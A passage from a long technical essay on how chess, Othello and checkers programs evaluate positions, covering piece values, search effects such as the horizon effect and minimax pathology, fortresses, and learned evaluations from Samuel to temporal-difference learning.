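A single pair term can reproduce much of this. Suppose a knight is worth 3, a queen is worth $q$, and each pair of a queen and an enemy knight subtracts $u$ from the queen's side's total. One queen balances three knights, so $q = 9+3u$, and three queens balance six knights, so $3q = 18+18u$. Solving these gives $q = 12$ and $u = 1$, so a queen is worth 12 minus 1 for each enemy knight.

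| Queens | Knights | Score for the queens, fixed values of 9 and 3 | Score for the queens, with the pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +3 | +4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +6 | +4 |
| 3 | 6 | +9 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | +6 | −6 |

The last row correctly shows the knights as favourites, although it didn't go into the calculation. The table also shows that trading one queen for two knights helps the queens, turning an even game of three queens against six knights into a lead of 4. Bala and Corbit discuss this plan in *Charge of the Light Brigade*, a forum thread with the same name as Muller's game, for a version with six knights and only three pawns on each side. Bala thought that two such trades should win easily. Muller replied that they are hard to force once the other program values its knights properly and keeps each of them guarded twice. He still thought the queens were probably winning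 against six knights, though only with a very deep search.

He didn't expect the trades to save the queens against seven knights. Two trades would leave one queen against three knights, which he considered badly lost for the queen when the pawns are close together. The pair term scores that position as even, so it doesn't fit every case. Corbit's remedy was a table with a separate entry for each combination of pieces. For example, three queens against six knights would be marked bad for the queens, and one queen against two knights would be marked good for the queen.

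The evidence for the exact balance is thin. Muller gave no count of games, and in another thread, *Baffling test position*, Louis Zulli reported a game between copies of Stockfish at three minutes a side in which the queens beat seven knights. Muller, posting as hgm, had already warned in that thread that ordinary engines would wrongly trade three knights for a queen and so waste the advantage. That would explain the result, but it also means that the outcome depends heavily on the piece values the players use.

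In a 2003 comment on The Chess Variant Pages, Robert Shimmin tried to build the levelling effect into the calculation of mobility by not counting any square where a piece could be captured for nothing or attacked by a weaker piece. Under this rule, bishops and knights can occupy the centre more easily.

### Adding squares to the formula

Pair terms still ignore where the pieces stand. A *piece-square table* supplies some of this information. It holds a bonus or penalty for each type of piece on each of the 64 squares, so a piece of type $t$ on square $s$ counts as

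$$
v_t + T_t(s),
$$

where $T_t(s)$ is the table's entry. A knight can have a penalty in the corner and a bonus in the centre, which covers the difference between two moves and eight on an empty board. A program only has to look the numbers up, so a table is nearly as fast as a fixed value.

A simple use for such a table is to give pawns on the edge files a lower value. They can capture in only one direction, and Kaufman found they are worth about 15% less than other pawns. He therefore thought it is usually good to capture towards the centre with an edge pawn, even if this leaves two pawns on the same file.

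Gupta and colleagues trained a network to predict Stockfish's score from a piece's type, colour and square. Knights scored badly in the corners and better nearer the enemy side, and pawns gained value after passing the fourth rank. These patterns match what players teach. But the scores don't quite measure the value of putting a piece on a square, because a knight often reaches a strong square in a position that was already good. *PAWN* used the same type of network as its baseline but trained it on values measured by removing pieces, which avoids much of this problem.

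Neither kind of term can distinguish between the two bishops on g7. A piece-square table gives them the same bonus because they stand on the same square. A pair term could depend on how many pawns White has, but not on whether they stand on the bishop's diagonal. A more detailed formula might score every pair of pieces on particular squares. With five types of piece besides the king, two colours and 64 squares, there are 640 combinations of piece and square, and about 200,000 pairs of them. Even that is insufficient, because a bishop on g7 attacks a knight on c3 only if f6, e5 and d4 are all empty, so the attack depends on the contents of five squares.

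### Dividing the credit

When pieces interact, it is also unclear how much of their combined value to credit to each one. On Kaufman's values, one bishop is worth 3.25 pawns and two are worth 7. Removing either bishop lowers the total by 3.75, so their values by removal add up to 7.5, half a pawn too much, because the bonus for the pair is counted twice. When pieces duplicate each other, their values by removal add up to too little. If one rook is worth 5 and two are worth 9.5, each has a value by removal of 4.5, for a total of 9.

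*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging over every order in which the pieces could join the board. In half of the orders, a bishop arrives before its partner and adds 3.25. In the other half, it arrives second and adds 3.75. Its Shapley value is the average, 3.5, and the two bishops' values add up to exactly 7. For $n$ pieces in a set $N$, the Shapley value of piece $x$ is

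$$
\phi_x = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{x\}}
\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,
\bigl[E(S\cup\{x\})-E(S)\bigr].
$$

Each $S$ is a set of pieces that might already be on the board when $x$ arrives, and the fraction is the share of arrival orders in which that happens. In a formula with pair terms, each piece gets its basic value plus half of every pair term it belongs to. The 1/16 for a knight and a friendly pawn is therefore split equally between them, whereas valuing each piece by removing it would count the full 1/16 for both.

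According to *PAWN*, Spinnato (2025) applied SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to engine scores by comparing positions with and without particular pieces. In a position with 30 pieces besides the kings, the full calculation would require scoring a position for each of the $2^{30}$ sets of pieces, or about a billion positions, compared with 31 for removing each piece once. A program can estimate the values from a sample of the sets, but many of them leave positions that are illegal or unlike anything in a real game, where an engine's score is least reliable. Because the values are shares of the engine's score, any mistake in that score also affects them.

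## What look-ahead search does to evaluation errors

Piece values, pair terms and square tables all give wrong scores in some positions. To choose a move, a program scores thousands or millions of positions several moves ahead, and minimax search picks one of those scores to represent each possible move. The search removes some errors and makes others worse.

### When an error turns into lost material

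Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, describes a position in which Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop on a4. The material balance counts this bishop as 3, like any other, although White can't save it. If the bishop retreats to b3, a black pawn attacks it by advancing to c4 and captures it on Black's next turn. A program that looks four half-moves ahead finds this loss without any term for trapped pieces.

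Many positional advantages turn into material, because a piece with few moves is easier to capture and an active one can attack more targets. A deep search that counts only material therefore detects part of what mobility terms estimate. Even when Beal and Smith gave positions random scores, play improved as the search got deeper.

James Gillogly wrote the chess program Tech in 1970. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it searched every line to a fixed depth and scored the final positions by material alone, using a little positional analysis only to choose between moves with equal scores. It finished second in the North American computer championships of 1971 and 1972.

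The competition was weak. Berliner reported that no program had yet held a rating above class C, just below the median for tournament players, and that the best programs searched about five half-moves ahead. He suspected that their design was near its limit because they had hardly improved between 1968 and 1973. He turned out to be wrong as computers got faster. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, name deeper minimax search as a key reason for the success of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But Deep Blue's evaluation was far more elaborate than Tech's, so its victory doesn't show how strong a program that evaluated only material could have become.

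### Following captures to the end

A material count is useless in the middle of an exchange, so programs add a *quiescence search*. When the regular search reaches its full depth, the program continues, but usually only with captures. Let $e(P)$ be the material balance in position $P$ for the player to move, and let $P_c$ be the position after a capture $c$. The quiescence score is

$$
q(P) = \max\left(e(P),\; \max_c\,[-q(P_c)]\right).
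$$

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. The first term lets a player decline to capture. Suppose material is level and White's rook can take a guarded pawn. White would gain 1 and then lose 5, for a total of −4, so White declines and the position scores 0. Without the first term, the program would score the position as if White had to make the losing capture.

Searching captures works well with fixed piece values, because a capture changes the material balance by a large amount that the program can calculate quickly. But the method assumes that a player who declines to capture can keep the present balance. That is false if the opponent is about to trap a piece or is attacking two pieces at once.

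### Choosing the highest score

Search can also increase the effect of errors. Suppose White has 30 equally good moves, and the program scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a pawn. The highest of 30 such errors is on average 2.04 standard deviations above zero, so the highest-scoring move is overrated by about one pawn on average.

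The *optimiser's curse* is that the highest of several estimates is probably too high, even if each one is right on average, because a positive error makes an estimate more likely to come first.

The inflated score does White no harm here, because all the moves are equally good. Adding half a pawn to every score would also be harmless, since the order would stay the same. If the moves' true values also have a standard deviation of half a pawn, the highest score is on average 1.44 pawns above the mean. Half of that lead is real, so the chosen move is on average 0.72 pawns better than the average move, compared with 1.02 if the evaluation had no errors. The chosen move's score is too high, but choosing the highest score is still the program's best policy.

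Evaluation errors cause harm when they are larger for some kinds of move than for others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with five actions worth \$10 each and five that lose \$20 each. If the estimates for the good actions are typically off by \$2 and those for the bad ones by \$100, the highest estimate will probably belong to a bad action.

An invented chess example shows how strong the effect can be. White has 25 quiet moves with a true value of 0, and the program's scores for them have a standard deviation of 0.2 pawns. White also has 5 wild moves with a true value of -0.5 pawns, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1 pawn. The highest score among the quiet moves averages 0.39, and the highest among the wild moves averages 0.66. A wild move gets the highest score overall about 64% of the time, whereas a program that moved at random would choose one 17% of the time.

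Unusual material can cause large evaluation errors. In Muller's tests, for example, most engines gave high scores to three queens against seven knights. If a series of trades leads to such a position, its inflated score will be higher than those of sound alternatives. A deeper search also examines more positions, so it is more likely to find one with a large error.

### The opponent's choice

The opponent's replies partly offset this optimism. In a search of two half-moves, Black picks the lowest score after each white move. Suppose each side has 30 moves, all positions are equally good, and the errors are as before. Each white move then gets a score about one pawn too low. White picks the highest of those 30 scores, which reduces the error. The same calculation applies to deeper searches.

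| Half-moves searched | Last choice | Average error in White's score, in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | +1.0 |
| 2 | Black | −0.6 |
| 3 | White | +0.7 |
| 4 | Black | −0.7 |

The evaluation error changes sign with each half-move but doesn't disappear. It is harmless if every line has the same length and spread of errors. However, quiescence search makes some lines longer than others, so the program may compare a score that is too high with one that is too low.

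Which side chooses last also affects how wild positions compare with quiet ones, so the same program would avoid complications at one search depth and seek them at the next. If Black chooses last from 30 replies, a wild position, where scores have a standard deviation of 1 pawn, looks 2 pawns too bad for White. A quiet position with a standard deviation of 0.2 looks only 0.4 too bad. One half-move deeper, White chooses last, and the wild position looks 1.2 pawns too good for White and the quiet one 0.2.

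These figures exaggerate the effect in real chess because they assume independent errors. Positions a few moves apart share most of their pieces and pawns, so their errors are similar. If White's pawns will shut in White's bishop for the next 20 moves, a fixed value overrates that bishop in every position a short search can reach. Minimax passes this error unchanged to the current position's score. Shannon wanted the evaluation function to concentrate on effects like this, which last longer than the lines a program can calculate.

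### Losses beyond the horizon

The horizon effect produces systematic errors because the program can choose an order of moves that delays a loss until just after the point where its search stops.

Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of his 1983 magazine article, describes an example where White's bishop is about to win Black's rook. Black has enough pawns to win easily without it, but instead of giving up the rook, many programs of the time put one pawn after another in the bishop's path.

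| Black's move | White's reply | Pawns lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn to f6 | Bishop takes pawn | 1 |
| Pawn to e5 | Bishop takes pawn | 2 |
| Pawn to d4 | Bishop takes pawn | 3 |
| Pawn to c3 | Bishop takes pawn | 4 |

At every turn, a short search compares losing a rook, worth 5, with losing one pawn. If Black gives up a pawn, the search stops before White can take the rook, so this option scores only −1. After four such choices, Black has lost the pawns that would have won the game, and the position is a draw.

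Berliner's trapped bishop shows why quiescence search doesn't prevent this. A program that searches three half-moves finds that White can push a pawn to e5, Black can take it, and the bishop can then retreat to b3. The quiescence search then looks only at captures, so it misses the pawn advance to c4 that traps the bishop. The program therefore gives up a pawn for nothing. On the next turn, the bishop is still threatened, and the program may give up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. By the customary values, White has now lost 3 pawns' worth of material, as much as the bishop was worth, and the bishop is still trapped. Berliner had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves, turning a large lead into a hopeless position.

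Opponents could provoke the error on purpose. In another of Friedel's positions, Black has a knight in the corner that White's king can take at once, but taking it loses the game to Black's pawns. Playing White against a commercial chess computer, Friedel moved his king away from the knight instead. The computer could have won by bringing its own king forward, but its search showed that White could then return and take the knight. It gave up one pawn and later another to delay losing the knight, and Friedel got a draw.

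Berliner also described a *positive horizon effect*, in which a program takes an apparent gain that won't last. In his example, White wants a knight on e5, but a black pawn can drive it away immediately. A program that searches five half-moves exchanges a pawn and then a rook before moving the knight, so the knight reaches e5 on the last half-move of the search. The evaluation adds a bonus for the knight, but Black can still attack it with the pawn on the next move, so White has made an irreversible exchange and gained nothing.

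Mac Hack, the 1967 program, checked its preferred line by searching it two half-moves further. Berliner noted that this catches threats that take one move to carry out but not slower ones. He proposed applying the same rules to moves in the regular search and the quiescence search. The UC Irvine lecture notes *ICS 180, Winter 1999* recommend searching further in lines where a player gives away a pawn, and less far in others. Such extensions and faster computers have made the old examples easy. A modern engine still won from the rook position when Friedel gave it a thousandth of a second per move.

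### When deeper search makes play worse

Searching deeper can make a program's decisions worse, even though it is the usual remedy for a bad search result. Two researchers independently discovered this effect, now called *minimax pathology*, around 1980. Don Beal built a simple mathematical model of minimax and, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, was surprised to find that the scores passed up the tree were slightly less reliable than the original evaluations. Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that for an infinite class of games, deeper search makes the choice of move more and more random, as long as the search doesn't reach the end of the game.

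The simplest of Nau's games gives each player two moves in every position and has no draws. If the player to move is winning, one move keeps the win and the other loses. If the player to move is losing, both moves lose. Suppose the evaluation labels each position as won or lost, with an independent 10% chance of error for each.

Searching one half-move ahead makes these labels less accurate on lost positions and only slightly more accurate on won ones. A lost position leads to two positions that are won for the opponent, and the search recognises the loss only if it labels both correctly. Accuracy on lost positions therefore falls from 0.90 to $0.9^2 = 0.81$. A won position leads to two positions, one lost and one won for the opponent. The search misses the win only if it labels both as won for the opponent. This has probability $0.1\times 0.9 = 0.09$, so accuracy on won positions rises from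 0.90 to 0.91.

The general rule is short. Let $w$ be the chance that the search labels a won position as won, and $l$ the chance that it labels a lost position as won. One half-move deeper, these become

$$
w' = 1-lw, \qquad l' = 1-w^2,
$$

and so

$$
w'-l' = w\,(w-l).
$$

The gap between the two chances lets the program tell wins from losses. Each extra half-move multiplies this gap by $w$, which is less than 1. If the program picks at random when both moves get the same label, it chooses the right move with probability $\tfrac12(1+w-l)$, where $w$ and $l$ are the values for the positions after its move.

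| Half-moves searched | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 59% |

Nau's explanation is that deeper search makes both moves increasingly likely to get the same score, so the program has to guess. His theorem holds for almost all distributions of evaluation errors and all but finitely many games in the family he studied.

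### Why chess mostly escapes

Nau already noted that chess and checkers don't seem to behave like this. His model unrealistically assumes that the evaluation is equally accurate at every depth and that its errors are independent. In the simple game, searching two half-moves is as reliable as searching one if the evaluation's error rate falls from 10% to 7% at the greater depth. Such a drop could easily happen in chess, because a longer search reaches more checkmates and more positions in which one side is far ahead, where a material count is usually right.

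An experiment in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013, a reissue of a 1985 paper) supports part of this explanation. Abramson ran the same program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made decisions worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various depths.

Another reason is that neighbouring positions are similar. A player who is a rook ahead usually stays about a rook ahead after a reasonable move, whereas in Nau's game every winning position is one step from a loss. Nguyen and Ramanujan explain that in later models, researchers gave each move a value and scored a final position by adding up the values of the moves that led to it. Positions that shared earlier moves then had similar scores, and the pathology disappeared.

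*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) combined the explanations. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, pathology is worst when players have many moves, neighbouring positions differ greatly in worth, and the evaluation function uses few distinct scores. A pure material count in whole pawns has few distinct scores, so it rates many moves as equal. Tech used positional tie-breaks to choose among such moves, which was better than guessing.

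It is less clear how similar neighbouring chess positions are. Nguyen and Ramanujan took positions where one side was ahead and measured the share of alternatives to the best move that lost the lead. They used Stockfish searches of about 20 half-moves and roughly 20,000 positions per sample. In 40 to 50% of the positions, this share was above 0.9. In their artificial games, minimax became pathological particularly when the share was at least 0.7, so chess looks surprisingly vulnerable. But they counted any change of sign in Stockfish's score as a change from winning to losing. If the best move scores +0.1 and all the others score −0.1, the share is 1, although every move probably leads to a draw. The measure therefore probably overstates how often the alternatives turn a win into a loss.

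Even in chess, looking further ahead can lead to worse decisions. Nau and colleagues found such situations in two endgames and concluded that this effect, called pathology, is more common than researchers had thought.

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero use *Monte Carlo tree search* instead of minimax. This method concentrates on promising moves and scores a position by averaging the evaluations along the lines it has examined from there. Independent errors tend to cancel in an average, but the average also includes lines with bad moves. In Nau's simple game, the position after the right move is won and the position after the wrong move is lost, a difference of 100 percentage points in the share of won positions. That difference halves with each further half-move, falling to about 0.1 points after ten. If a program explored all lines equally, the two moves would therefore become harder to tell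 apart as it searched further.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that more search can lead to worse decisions even if every evaluation is correct, as long as the program is set to explore widely enough. They also tested imperfect evaluations on 500 artificial games for each combination of settings. More search led to worse decisions under all settings when every alternative to the best move lost, but the effect almost disappeared when only half of the alternatives lost.

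## Positions and games where more material does not win

Search corrects a wrong score if the error leads to a gain or loss of material within a few moves. In some positions no such gain or loss follows, and one side keeps a large material lead until the game ends in a draw.

### Three small endings

The clearest examples have so few pieces that endgame tables give the result under best play. White is to move in every position below, and the scores use the usual piece values.

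| White | Black | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King g6, knights d5 and e5 | King h8 | +6 | Draw |
| King g6, knights d5 and e5 | King h8, pawn a5 | +5 | White wins |
| King g5, bishop d5, pawn h5 | King h8 | +4 | Draw |
| King g5, bishop d6, pawn h5 | King h8 | +4 | White wins |
| King g8, queen d4 | King b1, pawn a2 | +8 | Draw |
| King g8, queen e4 | King c1, pawn b2 | +8 | White wins |

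Two knights can't force mate against a bare king. In the first position, White can shut the king in by moving a knight from d5 to e7, but Black then has no legal move and isn't in check, so the game is drawn by stalemate. If Black also has a pawn on a5, the same knight move wins, because Black has to push the pawn and the other knight then mates on f7. The pawn turns a draw into a win for White even though it lowers White's score by 1. Shannon's mobility term doesn't help here, since a stalemated opponent has no moves, which is the best possible count for White.

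With a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, the result depends on the colour of the bishop's squares. Suppose the pawn promotes on h8, a dark square. A bishop on d5 moves only on light squares, so it cannot drive Black's king out of that corner, and taking away the squares next to the corner only produces stalemate. If the bishop is on d6 instead, it can attack the dark corner square, and White wins. Fixed piece values count either bishop as 3. A piece-square table could give d6 a bonus, but the bonus would be wrong in most other positions, because the colour matters so much only when White's last pawn is on an edge file and Black's king can reach the corner.

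White's queen usually beats a Black pawn that is one step from promotion. The queen gives check until Black's king has to block the pawn, White uses the free move to bring the other king closer, and the process repeats. This works against a pawn on b2 but not against one on a2, because Black's king blocks the a-pawn by going to a1, where the queen's last check has left it no way out. If White then brings the other king closer, Black is stalemated, so White has to let Black's king out and makes no progress. A pawn on c2 can often save Black too, because Black's king goes to the corner and taking the pawn is stalemate.

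A program that can consult the tables scores all six positions correctly, but the tables don't help when the same kind of draw arises with twenty pieces on the board. The code that consults the tables also still needs maintenance, and the release notes for Stockfish 17.1 (2025) list fixes to it.

### Fortresses

A *fortress* is a position where one side has less material but the other side can't break through, so best play leads to a draw. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) discusses an example from Mark Dvoretsky's endgame manual. White can take Black's queen with a knight, and every leading program of the time did so. Black recaptures with a pawn and then locks the remaining pawns, leaving White with a queen against a bishop but no way to break through. White could have won by leaving the queen alone, moving the king to a4 and bringing the knight to b3 to win a pawn.

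Guid and Bratko propose detecting fortresses by searching to several depths and comparing the scores. In a won position, the score normally keeps rising because deeper searches find further gains, whereas in a fortress it stops rising because there are none to find. After the queen capture, the program Rybka put White's lead between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. The scores of Rybka and another leading program, Houdini, also levelled off for twelve fortresses from Dvoretsky's book.

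A flat score shows that the program has found no way forward, but the cause may be a flaw in its evaluation rather than a fortress. An older version of Rybka gave every won position with king and rook against king the same score, 4.92, when it searched at least four half-moves ahead, so its scores didn't favour moves that brought mate closer. Searching ten half-moves, it failed to win 19 of 100 games that started 16 moves from mate against perfect defence. When it searched only two, its scores rose during the game, and it won every time from randomly chosen positions. Guid and Bratko also didn't measure how often ordinary won positions produce flat scores, so the method's false-alarm rate is unknown.

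The same idea can help a program find a breakthrough. In another of Dvoretsky's positions, White seems unable to make progress but wins by giving up two of the last three pawns. Rybka's default search didn't recommend the first sacrifice even at a depth of 30 half-moves, because the gain was too far ahead to outweigh the immediate loss of material, as in the horizon effect. When Guid and Bratko made the program calculate an exact score for every move, the sacrifice at first scored well below the alternatives. Its score rose with depth while theirs stayed flat, and at 17 half-moves it ranked first. They suggest that once the best move's score stops rising, a program should examine any move whose score is still rising, even if that score is lower.

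### The Penrose position

In March 2017, the newly founded Penrose Institute published a position that the mathematician Roger Penrose composed to defeat computers but not people. *Penrose Puzzle*, by the forum user zenpawn, gives the full position. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5.

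| Black's pieces | Customary value | Legal moves if it were Black's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 0 |
| Two rooks | 10 | 0 |
| Three bishops | 9 | 19 |
| Five pawns | 5 | 0 |

In one position, Black is 29 points ahead, but the queen, rooks, king and pawns are stuck behind one another. Black's three bishops move on dark squares, while White's pawns stand on light ones. White draws by moving the king from one light square to another. The only mistakes are advancing the pawn on c6 and capturing a rook. Capturing a rook wins 5 points but lets Black's pieces out.

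ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that, in a drawn position, the programs Fritz 13 and Houdini put Black ahead by 31.72 and 24.91 pawns. Adding a plain mobility term would make the error worse. White has 7 legal moves to Black's 19, so Shannon's formula would add 1.2 pawns to Black's lead for bishop moves that achieve nothing. With two of the bishops removed, Fritz found the draw in seconds, probably because it had far fewer useless moves to examine.

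The institute hoped the puzzle would show how human thinking differs from a computer's. It shows that the programs' scores were badly wrong, although their play was fine. Datta writes in *CHESS#1244* that a program playing White plays the right moves even though it scores its position as lost. It can do this because it only compares moves, and waiting scores better than letting Black's pieces out. Playing Black, it would move its bishops around pointlessly, but no other moves would win either.

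A wrong score can make a program lose when it still has to choose whether to enter a fortress. ChessBase shows a 1992 chess study in which White is eight pawns behind and can draw only by giving up still more material. Programs playing White chose other moves and lost.

### Recent programs

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested several programs on 53 positions, including Penrose's position, Dvoretsky's fortresses and variations on both. A program got a position right if its score after searching was close to the true result. With 20 minutes per position, Stockfish 8, which had no neural network, got 32% right, AlphaZero got 45%, and Stockfish 15 got 57%. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, got 58%, one position more than Stockfish 15. The special code mattered more with two minutes per position, when Crystal still got 54% while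 Stockfish 15 fell to 42%. These positions were meant to be difficult, so the results don't show how often programs misjudge fortresses in ordinary games.

The researchers also started half of a more lightly trained AlphaZero's practice games from puzzle positions, without giving it the answers. Its success rate on these positions rose from 4% to 96%. After practising on 36 of them, it judged 15 of the other 17 correctly. But when the 17 held-out positions were all versions of one Penrose puzzle, and the practice set contained none, it got only 2 right. AlphaZero could thus learn to recognise particular kinds of fortress, but this learning carried over poorly to a new kind.

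A game from a computer tournament shows that the error also occurs in play. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes how Leela Chess Zero built a fortress against Stockfish in a lost position. Stockfish scored the position at +7 after examining 11 billion positions and kept its score above +3 for more than 100 moves, but the game was drawn. Monroe and Chalmers's largest network, without any search, gave a 76% chance of a draw and assigned 93% of its move probability to the only move that holds the draw. They chose the example to show their network's strengths, so it doesn't establish that such networks are generally reliable in these positions.

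Stockfish 18, released in 2026, evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", according to its developers. They credit improvements to the search, including a method that adjusts evaluations using patterns found while searching. They give no test results for fortresses, and the release notes for Stockfish 19 report changes to the neural network but don't mention fortresses.

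### Giving up material for mobility

The side with less material can also win in open positions. In another game that Monroe and Chalmers discuss, Leela Chess Zero won as Black after advancing a pawn to b4 and trapping Stockfish's rook on b3, where White's own pawn on b2 helped shut it in. The large network gave Black a 40% chance of winning and a 54% chance of a draw, for an expected score of 67%. When the researchers removed the pawn on b2, the trap no longer worked and Black's expected score fell to 56%, even though White had one pawn fewer. The pawn's value to White, measured by removing it, was therefore negative.

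Paul Morphy's game against the Duke of Brunswick and Count Isouard, played at the Paris opera in 1858, is probably the best-known example of sacrificing material for activity. Morphy, playing White, gave up a knight for two pawns and then a rook for a knight. After his 14th move, he had 27 points of material to Black's 30, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9.

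| | White | Black | Contribution to Shannon's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 27 | 30 | −3.0 |
| Weak pawns | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Legal moves | 48 | 18 | +3.0 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.5** |

One of Black's rooks can't move because it shields the king from White's bishop. The other rook has one move, and Black's bishop has none. Together, these three pieces are worth 13 points but have only one legal move. Two moves later Morphy, playing White, also sacrificed his queen, then gave checkmate with his last rook and bishop while 10 points behind in material.

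Shannon would not have applied his formula here, because the position isn't quiet, and the score of +0.5 greatly understates White's advantage. A program doesn't need a mobility term to find the final queen sacrifice, since a short search finds the mate. The knight sacrifice on move 10 is harder to find, because the mate came 14 half-moves later. A program that searched less deeply would need some other reason to give up a knight, and the difference in mobility provides one.

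### Othello

Such positions are exceptions in chess, but for most of a game of Othello, a lead in discs is a poor guide to who will win, even though the player with more discs at the end wins. Players take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. The new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all the trapped discs flip to that colour. A player who can't do this has to pass.

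In Othello, a legal move must be on an empty square next to an opponent's disc. Each disc next to an empty square is a possible target, so a player with many of them gives the opponent many moves. Suppose White has the four centre squares and Black has the twelve squares around them.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Discs | 12 | 4 |
| Legal moves | 0 | 20 |

Black has three times as many discs as White but has to pass, because no white disc touches an empty square. White can play on any of the 20 squares around the ring of black discs. The position is artificial, but the same thing happens more gradually in real games, where the player with more discs tends to have fewer moves and to run out of safe ones first.

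After that, the player has to make harmful moves, typically next to a corner, which let the opponent take the corner. A corner disc never flips, because no line of discs can have it in the middle, and it protects discs of the same colour beside it along the edge. Taking a corner can flip up to six discs in each of three directions. Together with the new disc, these flips can change the difference between the players' disc counts by up to 37, so one move can wipe out a lead built up over most of the game.

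Strong programs therefore scored other features. Paul Rosenbloom's IAGO, from the early 1980s, combined mobility with *stability*, a measure of how safe discs are from being flipped. It counted the moves available now and estimated future mobility from the exposed discs. Lee and Mahajan's BILL evaluated patterns using precomputed tables. Buro explains that a program can judge all four edges this way by adding four stored numbers, and he says BILL's success showed how effective such tables are.

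His own program, Logistello, stored all 13 of its pattern and mobility features in tables. It used the number of discs on the board only to measure how far the game had progressed and choose the weights for that stage. With about 22 squares still empty, it stopped using these features and searched for the actual result of the game. From October 1993 until the paper appeared in 1995, Logistello won 12 of the 14 international tournaments it entered.

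The tournament record reflects Logistello's search as well as its evaluation. Buro also reports a more direct comparison by Moriarty and Miikkulainen, who used simulated evolution to train neural networks for Othello. Once their best network had evolved to use mobility, it won 70% of its games against a program with no mobility features, even though the network searched only one half-move ahead and the program searched three. Mobility more than made up for two half-moves of search, at least against that opponent. The networks had evolved by playing fixed programs, so the result may partly reflect weaknesses in those programs.

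### Leads that last and leads that help

Material works better in chess than in Othello partly because a lead in chess usually lasts. Captured pieces don't return, except through promotion, and most moves leave the balance unchanged. In Pav's sample of Lichess games, the next move was a capture in only about a quarter of positions. In Othello, every move adds one disc and flips at least one other, so the difference between the players changes by at least 3 each time, and the current count is a poor guide to the count ten moves later.

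Even a lasting material lead helps only if the extra pieces can do something useful. An extra queen in an open chess position adds about a dozen moves, and the opponent has to guard against all of them. In the Penrose position, Black also keeps the queen, but it has no moves. In the ending of queen against a pawn on a2, the queen causes the stalemate by controlling the corner squares. In antichess, an extra piece adds captures that its owner may be forced to make, and Pav's estimates give most pieces negative values.

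Both conditions can also fail for only part of a player's material. In Othello, the opponent can't flip corner discs or the edge discs they protect, so a lead in those discs lasts. IAGO's stability term was in effect a material count that gave little weight to discs the opponent could soon take back.

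## Evaluations learned from play

Logistello's programmer fitted its weights to finished games before it entered tournaments. A program can also adjust its weights while it plays, by comparing its score for one position with its score a move or two later. The first well-known program to do this played checkers.

### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Arthur Samuel, 1959) describes a program whose evaluation was much like Shannon's. It added 16 terms, such as mobility and control of the centre, to a term for the difference in pieces, which counted a king as one and a half ordinary men. The program itself chose the 16 terms from a list of 38 and set their weights.

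Samuel's program stored the score of the position after each of its moves. On its next turn it searched ahead to get a new score, then subtracted the stored score to get a difference Samuel called *delta*. If delta was positive, the old score had probably been too low, so terms that had raised it deserved more weight and terms that had lowered it deserved less. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each term and the sign of delta, and gave the largest weights to the terms with the highest correlations. It regularly replaced the least useful term with one from the reserve list.

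Samuel never let the program change the weight for pieces. He regarded it as part of the program's instructions, because reversing its sign would make the program learn to play give-away checkers better and better. A footnote gives a second reason. The program was trained to make each score match a later one, and an evaluation that never changes, such as Samuel's example of counting the squares on the board, does this perfectly. Fixing the weight for pieces prevents this because the score then changes with every capture, and the other terms have to predict those changes.

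Samuel's program mostly learned which positions lead to gaining pieces. Its other weights were set by reference to material, and nothing in the procedure could correct the material term itself. In checkers, a player loses by being unable to move, usually because they have no pieces left. Gaining pieces and winning the game are therefore nearly the same goal, but a player who is ahead in pieces still has to turn that lead into a win. After 28 games, the program usually won quickly once it was ahead, but it still couldn't win with two kings against one in the corner where the defence is strongest.

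The results for mobility are harder to interpret. After 42 games of a second, more stable series, the program had dropped its plain counts of all moves and of safe moves. Yet four of its five largest learned weights belonged to terms that combined mobility with another feature, such as control of the centre. Perhaps mobility matters in checkers mainly in combination with other features, but Samuel's terms overlapped so much that the weight could easily have gone to one instead of another. In the first series, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point in 28 games.

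By the end of that series, the program played like a "better-than-average player". It needed only 8 to 10 hours of machine time to play better than Samuel.

### Moving each score towards the next

Sutton, who put *temporal-difference learning* into general form in 1988, calls Samuel's program its earliest and best-known use. The method treats each score as a prediction of the result and moves it towards the prediction made one step later, when the end of the game is closer. It moves the last prediction towards the actual result.

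Let $v_t$ be the predicted result at step $t$ of a game with $N$ steps, and let $v_N$ be the actual result. The temporal difference is

$$
d_t = v_{t+1}-v_t .
$$

After the game, the program changes its weights $w$ by

$$
w \leftarrow w+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\nabla v_t\sum_{j=t}^{N-1}\lambda^{\,j-t}d_j .
$$

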